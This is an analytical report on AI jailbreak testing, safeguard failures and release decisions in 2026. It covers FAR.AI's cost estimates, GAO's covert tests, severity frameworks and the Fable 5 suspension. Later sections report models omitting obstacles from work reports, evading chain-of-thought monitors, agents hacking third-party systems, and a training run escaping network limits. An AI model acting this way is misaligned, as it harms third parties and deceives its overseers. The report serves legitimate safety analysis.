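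*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, built a tool that recombines them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions. The estimate assumes the attacker has the same tool.

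Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards. An attack that worked in every area cost an estimated $58 to find, and one that worked only for cyberattacks cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. All four models faced the same attacks, so a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to dismiss. The low prices seem too low for an attacker who doesn't have FAR.AI's tool and would first have to build one. But the figures may also be too high, because they assume an attacker who makes little effort to learn from each result. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks.

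### The US government's covert test

Most safeguard evaluations involve some cooperation from the developer, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, didn't tell the companies it was testing them. Its report, released on 18 November 2026, describes how investigators that spring obtained plans for violent attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The report quickly led to calls for mandatory testing.

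GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. All four platforms refused some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time and had usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. They checked the results through their own research, site visits and outside experts, and judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and the wrong date for the intended event.

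Both scenarios were physical attacks, so the test is only indirect evidence about safeguards against hacking. Developers often use separate classifiers for different subjects, and Davies' figures show how much protection can vary from one subject to another. The models were also old when the report came out. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

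Anthropic objected that nobody had tried to write the same plans without a chatbot, so GAO's test couldn't show how much the chatbots had helped. The criticism is fair, especially since the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO accepted that such a comparison would have value, but said its review had not set out to measure how much time a chatbot saves an attacker. It also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that readers shouldn't use the results to compare platforms.

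Even without a baseline, it is clear that the safeguards failed, because the products gave a kind of help that the companies had decided they shouldn't give. How useful that help would be to a terrorist is a separate question.

The covert testing also checked whether a company would notice a suspicious customer and act in time, which cooperative tests often leave out. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied that it moderates accounts differently by type and that GAO's paid American accounts carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If paid American accounts are moderated less strictly, a serious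 attacker has a good reason to pay for one.

One company told GAO that about a third of its model's replies to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. OpenAI reviewed 325 replies and seems to have judged that only three fell short of its policies. It says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind those three, though nobody outside the company has verified this. The investigators still got what they wanted, even though a failure rate below 1% would be good by most measures.

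### Why repeated tries matter

A safeguard that rarely fails can still let a persistent attacker through. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300.

The same arithmetic applies to Cisco's results. If a model fails 2.74% of the time, ten independent tries would succeed at least once in about 24% of cases, almost exactly the rate that Conley and Chang found for GPT-5.4 over longer conversations. So some of the apparent weakness in longer conversations may just come from giving the attacker more chances. This makes little practical difference to the developer, because real attackers get those chances too.

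Real tries aren't independent, however, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If a safeguard reliably blocks one particular prompt, sending it 300 times gains the attacker nothing. But most attackers change their approach after a refusal, and they may learn something from each one about where the limit lies, so their later tries are often better than their first. Once they find a universal jailbreak, the 99% figure means little, because they can reuse the jailbreak again and again. If they share it, thousands of other people will succeed on their first try.

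In 2024, UK AISI tested four models, all now long out of date, by repeating the same attack five times and got harmful answers in 90–100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If the five tries were independent, a success rate of 37% per try would have been enough to reach 90%, so a developer who reported only the single-try rate would have made its model look much safer than it was.

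Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If each try blocked by the invented 99% safeguard described earlier also has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker gets about 17 tries per account on average. The chance of success before a ban falls from near-certainty to 17%, however patient the attacker is. But an attacker with ten accounts would still succeed 84% of the time, so bans work well only if new accounts are hard to get, and they don't work at all on a downloaded open-weight model.

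A 5% chance of a ban might seem too low because detection rates are much higher. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

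Because nearly all users are harmless, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce about 78 correct flags and 999 false ones, so Anthropic could hardly ban everyone it flagged. The assessments include a priority score for human review, which takes time. The 78% is also a share of what another classifier caught, so it excludes any misuse that both systems missed.

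Monitoring that happens after the model replies is too late if the attacker needed only one answer. It should work better against hacking, where an intrusion can take hundreds of steps and a ban halfway through might stop it. Developers could test this by letting their red team continue after a successful jailbreak and recording how far it gets before the company notices.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" establishes

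Developers often report that testers spent some number of hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak. This gives a minimum estimate of how long one takes to find, but doesn't show that none exists. If similar testers needed fewer than about 330 hours on average to find one, a 1,000-hour search would come up empty less than 5% of the time. A developer whose testers find nothing in 1,000 hours can therefore be fairly confident that the average is higher than about 330 hours.

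This calculation is valid only if every hour of testing is equally useful, which is rarely true. A hundred people who spend ten hours each will probably miss an attack that takes one person fifty hours to work out. Testers who worked before the last repair or classifier change were testing a system that no longer exists. The testers may also have lacked the skills of the attackers the safeguards are supposed to stop.

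The number of testing hours can also sound more impressive than it is, because a popular product attracts many attackers. If a thousand hobbyists spend five hours each, they put in 5,000 hours, possibly over a single weekend, and only one of them has to succeed and post the result. The company's testers can't match that, but they can find the easier jailbreaks first, which gives the company time to fix them.

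An attack that unlocked 70% of the dangerous requests in a subject area wouldn't meet FAR.AI's threshold for "universal", although it would be very useful to a criminal. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 in July therefore doesn't contradict the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June. FAR.AI says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so when testers fail to find a universal jailbreak, it is reasonable to assume that one exists and would take longer to find. The safeguards can still be good enough for release if the attacker named at the start lacks the resources for that longer search. But the estimate of how long the search would take needs regular updating, because a new automated attack can do in an afternoon what previously took experts weeks. A model that withstood 1,000 hours of testing with last year's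 methods may fail within an hour against a new one.

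## Rating a bypass and deciding whether to release

Testers will miss some jailbreaks, so a developer needs a way to judge how serious each new one is, and someone has to decide whether the model can stay in use in the meantime. In June 2026 the industry and the US government had no agreed way to do either, and a dispute over one bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

### How Fable 5 went offline

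In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its own testers, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one.

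At least one team got further than this suggests. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cites the model card for Fable 5, Anthropic's published document about the model's testing. According to the card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. But someone who heard only about the thousands of hours would probably not guess that a skilled team had a working jailbreak within hours.

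Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. After learning of the Amazon report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

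Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon on the problem and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their negotiations had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

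### Was the order justified?

The government had a fairly good reason to worry. A source that officials called a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a way past a model's safeguards, which had lasted three days in public. According to Anthropic, the unrestricted version of the model was better at hacking than nearly all human experts. Officials couldn't know whether criminals had found the same technique. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they target high-risk subjects.

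Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. It also complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

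The comparison with weaker models is the most important claim in the dispute, and it comes from Anthropic. The company doesn't say how many attempts the other models had, or whether its testers pointed those models at the faulty code, which would make the flaws much easier to find. The claim is still more credible than most companies' statements about their own products, because Amazon and the government also had the report and could have run the same models, so Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by making it up.

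Even if the comparison is right, it covers only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, and someone else might have got more with the same technique. A request to review a program and fix its flaws looks much the same whether the flaws are trivial or so obscure that only a few experts could find them. A technique that gets such requests past the classifier might therefore produce more dangerous results on a program whose flaws are harder to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but doesn't say how thoroughly it checked.

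Anthropic's description of the output as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also a little generous. In a later post, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the code Fable 5 wrote for Amazon was a failure of the safeguard, even if many other models would have written it.

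CAISI's opinion might have settled the question, but it is public only secondhand. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, so the tests probably took place, but the account of the praise comes from Anthropic. If CAISI did think so highly of the *old* safeguards, its view is awkward for the Commerce Department, which issued the order and includes CAISI. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides some independent support for the new safeguards, since its researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July.

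Outside critics have faulted both the government and the developers. CNAS thinks the government needed a standing process, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity before choosing a response. AI Frontiers puts more responsibility on the developers and says they must give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks.

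A suspension of a few days seems defensible, but not the order as written. The order excluded people by nationality, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. It also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had far fewer safeguards to bypass. The government's main question was whether Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers anything that weaker models would not. CAISI could probably have answered it in a few days by running the same code through several models.

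### What a wider blocking margin costs

Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases its new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it gives no figure for variants of the attack. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and users were already complaining about Fable 5's wide safety margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups to decide which should fall inside that margin.

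| Group | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
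| Benign use | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to an intrusion | allow, apart from mistakes |

Classifiers have trouble separating high-risk from low-risk requests because the boundary depends partly on what other companies' models can do. It may also depend on how obscure a flaw is, which nobody knows until the model has found it. The wide margin is a crude solution that blocks most requests that look like a search for flaws, including the dangerous ones.

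A classifier with low error rates can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Now suppose the developer narrows the margin, so the classifier catches only 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Four more harmful requests get through and about 10,000 more harmless ones get an answer, which is 2,500 for each additional harmful one. That trade is well worth making if the harmful requests are for simple password-guessing scripts, but not if they are for working attacks on a power grid. A developer therefore can't choose a sensible margin from error rates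 alone, and needs some estimate of how much damage a missed request could do.

The averages also don't show whose work is blocked. If only 50,000 of the million requests involve debugging or security, and nearly all the false positives are among them, the wider margin blocks about 40% of the legitimate work in that group and very little of anyone else's. The people most affected would include many of the defenders the safeguards are supposed to help.

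Anthropic makes blocking less disruptive by sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 returned, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The weaker model's answer is probably good enough for a programmer with a simple bug, but it is less useful to someone who chose Fable 5 because the weaker model had already failed.

A developer can also start with a very wide margin and narrow it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In August, Anthropic reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model in its tests. The company says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after figures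 for harmful requests missed, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy and how much from greater permissiveness.

The biology figures suggest that some of the false positives at launch came from a lack of time rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and usefulness. The figures don't carry over to hacking, where attackers and defenders make the same request even more often.

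### Two scales for the severity of a jailbreak

When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks on four criteria.

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
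- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Anthropic uses capability gain to refer to expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponisation to refer to expertise in using AI models. A jailbreak might produce something that would impress a professional hacker but need an expert in prompting to make it work, or it might need little prompting skill but produce nothing a professional would find impressive.

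Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total sets a minimum rating. SecurityBrief UK reports that the highest totals fall into CJS-4. The assessor can't lower the rating but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix.

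Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a very similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The framework also gives four scores, each from 0 to 3.

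| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no improvement on existing models and tools | hacking ability similar to the model's without safeguards |
| Capability scope | works for one specific action or target | works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | a highly skilled person must steer it | a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
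| Ease of discovery | takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

The framework measures severity by capability gain and scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and discovery. It adds these scores to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that offers no new capability can't reach a high rating by being easy to find and use.

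This rule matters because a simple total can give the same score to bypasses that shouldn't be treated as equally urgent. Suppose a well-known prompt makes a model help with many kinds of attack, but free tools can already do all of them just as well. The prompt scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 9. A secret technique that released a model's full hacking ability could also total 9 if it were very hard to find.

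Version 1.0 is a trial. Kumari says in *Explained*, a guide for Business Standard, that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on it yet. The Forum could clarify how to rate a jailbreak of a model that is no better at hacking than free alternatives. A complete jailbreak would restore the model's full ability, which suggests a 3 for capability gain, but would give the attacker nothing new, which suggests a 0. The Forum presumably intends the 0.

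### The Amazon bypass and an imagined universal jailbreak

To see how the Forum's framework works, suppose a well-funded team spends weeks on Fable 5 and finds a prompt that makes it as useful to hackers as Mythos 5. A novice could paste in the prompt and let the model carry out an attack, but the team keeps the prompt secret. The table compares this bypass with the one Amazon reported. The scores are rough judgements, not official ratings.

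| | Amazon-reported bypass | Imagined universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models could do the same, according to Anthropic | 3: full hacking ability |
| Capability scope | 1: several flaws found and one exploit written | 3: many unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | 1: simple to ask, but a person must turn the results into an attack | 3: a novice can use it |
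| Ease of discovery | 2: researchers found it within days | 0: weeks of expensive expert work |
| Simple total | 4 | 9 |
| Likely rating | lowest level, because capability gain is 0 | high or critical |

On these scores, the Amazon bypass called for a routine repair, not a worldwide suspension. But that result depends almost entirely on the score for capability gain, which is based on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If further testing had shown that the technique could also find flaws the other models missed, capability gain might have risen to 2. The total would have been only 6, but there would no longer have been a zero holding down the final rating. An assessor should therefore spend most of their time on capability gain, ideally by trying the technique on harder targets and giving other models the same code and the same number of attempts.

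The universal jailbreak would become more dangerous if someone published it. Its score for ease of discovery would rise from 0 to 3 and its total from 9 to 12, even though the model and the technique would be the same. A developer should probably fix a secret jailbreak like this as though it were already public, since the developer may get no warning before it leaks.

Both frameworks measure capability gain against what is already available, which makes sense for estimating how much additional harm a jailbreak could cause. Blocking Fable 5 from doing something that a free model does equally well protects hardly anyone. But this means the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else. If another company released a model as capable as Mythos 5 with no safeguards, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might score zero the next day. That score would accurately measure what the jailbreak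 added but would be a very poor guide to public safety. The frameworks can help a company prioritise repairs, but regulators would need another way to decide how much hacking ability should be publicly available at all.

CNAS proposed its own criteria in June, and one of them, *depth*, has no exact equivalent in the industry's systems. It rates whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. A depth rating would have captured an important change during UK AISI's work on Fable 5, where the same jailbreak went from single exchanges to agent tasks within days. The Forum's score for ease of deployment partly overlaps with depth because automated jailbreaks score higher, but a fully automatic jailbreak could still fail halfway through a long intrusion.

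None of these scores comes with a rule for who should do the rating. A developer knows its model best, but it has a strong reason to conclude that a jailbreak is minor, particularly when the alternative is losing its main product. A rival that reports the jailbreak may have the opposite incentive. These incentives are reason enough to have an independent body check the capability-gain score in any disputed case. This doesn't require assuming bad faith by Amazon or Anthropic, which are partners in the industry's work on jailbreak severity.

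Each rating should also call for a particular response. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying initial fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and is creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. CNAS lists a wider range of responses, including patching the jailbreak, limiting access to verified users, and cutting off public access. It adds that the government can help likely targets strengthen their defences, which may be quicker than fixing the model. If officials and companies had agreed in advance which ratings called for which response, they could have spent June debating the jailbreak's rating instead of whether the government was justified in recalling the model.

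### Release, restrict, delay or cancel

After testing, a developer has to weigh the jailbreaks it knows about, those it expects others to find, and any problems with the model's own behaviour. It can release the model with safeguards, limit it to vetted users, delay it or cancel it. It can also combine these choices, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Releasing Fable 5 with safeguards made sense because most people wanted it for things unrelated to hacking. Anthropic runs the model on its own service, so it could also change the safeguards after release. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and stop them. Developers of open-weight models can do neither, so they should need much stronger evidence before release.

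The case for vetted access is that defenders can use a model's full hacking ability to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic chose vetted access for Mythos 5, through the Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI did something similar with the most dangerous functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September 2026. Axios reported that month that OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and would limit access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a test of whether the model declines to attack a decoy during difficult ExploitGym problems, the same kind of task that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

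The US government seems to have trusted vetting more than safeguards. It let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5, although Mythos 5 was more dangerous in the hands of anyone with access. This is reasonable if the partners are trustworthy and keep their accounts secure. But a stolen account would give an attacker nearly everything the model can do, without a jailbreak. Vetted programmes also tend to favour large, well-known organisations and leave out many small ones that need help with their defences.

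Delay is most attractive when the developer knows what is wrong and expects to fix it soon. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within about two and a half weeks of the export-control order. If its testers had found the Amazon technique before launch, delaying the release by that long would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing a product from, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could have known this in advance, and a developer that waited until its testers found nothing would probably never release a model. Anthropic rejected a delay over biology for a related reason. It estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have held back the whole model by weeks or months, and thought it better to release it with almost all biology blocked.

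OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of the model's own behaviour, not a jailbreak. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Classifiers that screen users' requests don't help much with this, because the user may have asked for something harmless. Vetting users doesn't help much either, since an honest customer's agent could still attack someone else's system. After the summer's breaches, OpenAI had good reason to take this weakness seriously.

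On 17 November, less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the company's new model for users' hardest projects. The cancellation therefore worked rather like a delay, except that OpenAI replaced the model instead of just adding safeguards to it. The replacement also came out at a commercially convenient time, a few days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money. Any developer faces this sort of pressure when it decides whether its own model is ready, though the timing is not evidence that OpenAI rushed.

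GPT-6.2 Astra's test results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as reporting that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting what it refuses. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. On most other tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the two performed about equally well.

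Omitting obstacles is uncomfortably close to one of OpenAI's stated reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be a large improvement on the cancelled version, because the results Mowshowitz quotes compare it only with GPT-6 Astra. Running the same tests on all three models would show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra or decided to accept some of them.

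## Why experts expect more failures

When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September 2026, a spokesperson said the company did not think this pause would be its last, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Many outside experts also expect more trouble, but their predictions differ, and some are much easier to check than others.

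For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR studied whether agents inside the big AI companies could set up a "rogue deployment", roughly a group of agents that keeps running outside the company's control. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) reports that METR thought the agents of February and March could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, because capabilities were advancing so fast. Both parts of this assessment have held up fairly well. By the time OpenAI's staff found the agents responsible for the Hugging Face attack in July, those agents had administrator control of a research cluster, but OpenAI then shut down the main model involved within a week.

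Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) makes a larger and more speculative forecast in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. He told senators that if AI companies automate their own research, they will run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which had about a thousand agents. He puts the chance of that automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Hundreds of thousands of agents would have far more opportunities to cause trouble, but the forecast doesn't include how often each one would.

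Security analysts' predictions have a mixed record. In January 2026, TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) collected predictions for the year. Paddy Harrington of Forrester predicted that a company's use of AI agents would cause a public breach and lead to dismissals. The breach came in July, though it resulted from an internal test. Marcus Sachs of the Center for Internet Security expected fully automated attacks to become a mainstream threat. He was probably early, since in November GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still listed agents that carry out several stages of an attack as an emerging trend.

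### Tests that models outgrow

One reason to expect more failures is that models' hacking ability may grow faster than testers can renew their tests. UK AISI tracks this ability by the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete on its own, measured against human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

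If the hardest tasks in a test are four times as long as the best model can manage today, models will reach that length after two doublings. That takes 16 months at the November rate but a little over nine months at the February rate. After that, the best model passes nearly every task and its score no longer shows how capable it is, so the developer may choose safeguards that are too weak.

AISI's estimate covers a narrow set of tasks, requires the model to succeed 80% of the time and limits it to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains. An attacker with more money and patience could get more out of the same model. But models are not equally good at every stage of an attack. In The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*, Teo Xiang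 Zheng of the security company Ensign InfoSecurity described tests of ten frontier models. All ten broke into simulated systems and six completed every objective in at least two runs, but the models were less reliable at later steps such as evading security software.

The US National Academies also think AI's cyber capabilities are developing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. This is a strong reason to replace tests at least once a year, but a weaker reason to expect safeguards to fail more often, because the 40-fold rise in the time AISI's red team needed suggests that safeguards are improving too.

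### Rare failures and small tests

Anthropic's July review found three breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Six runs were involved, but four of them attacked the same company in the same exercise and are counted here as one breach. If every run carried that risk, a test of 10,000 runs would have a (1 − 1/47,000)^10,000, or about 81%, chance of showing no breach. A developer would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A million runs would produce about 21 breaches, so a developer could see none in a large test and still have them regularly once it used the model more.

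The rate is also based on only three incidents, so even if all the assumptions were right, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of a breach. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in exercises that the same contractor had built and that had internet access by mistake. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with similar faults, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs. The risk was probably concentrated in a few of the 141,006 runs, with almost none in most of the others.

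Suppose a developer's 10,000 runs consist of 100 exercises, each repeated 100 times, and that a faulty exercise leads to a breach in 80% of its runs while a sound one never does. An average of one breach in 47,000 runs would then mean that about one exercise in 37,600 is faulty. The developer would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no breaches, instead of 81%, and a 0.3% chance of seeing about 80.

So repeating the same exercises reveals even less than the simple calculation suggests. But testers can easily remedy this by deliberately building the fault into a test. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are newer than Mythos 5, misbehaved in about 30% of runs of Anthropic's simulated exercise. Ten runs would have a 97% chance of exposing a model like that.

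Developers have difficulty anticipating which faults to test for. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has now added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain. Developers who suspect such gaps are likely to learn more from a thousand varied exercises than from a hundred thousand repetitions of familiar ones.

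### Ordinary mistakes, often found late

Accidentally leaving a test environment connected to the internet did little harm when AI models couldn't do much with the connection. People still make this mistake, and now it can lead to a break-in. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Developers will have more chances to make such mistakes as they hire more contractors and run more tests.

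They will also rely on safety systems that can fail. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got past its network limits and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. This is more worrying than some of the summer's incidents because the run continued even though OpenAI was now watching for this sort of behaviour and noticed it in time.

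Careful testers may be able to avoid these problems. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's initial scan missed something, and METR's may have too.

Developers have often learned of a breach weeks or months after it happened. The Australian breach below involved a government portal for health statistics.

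| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems | January | August |
| OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal | June | August |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | within 15 minutes |

Monitoring has clearly improved, but probably by less than the table shows. If a breach in September takes as long to find as the one in January, nobody will know about it until April 2027.

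Slow discovery can cause further failures because the original fault stays in place. If Anthropic had found the January breach at once, it would have had a good reason to check the same contractor's other exercises before the April one. Victims may learn of a breach even later than the company does. OpenAI knew about the Australian breach in August but, according to The Straits Times, told the authorities only on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

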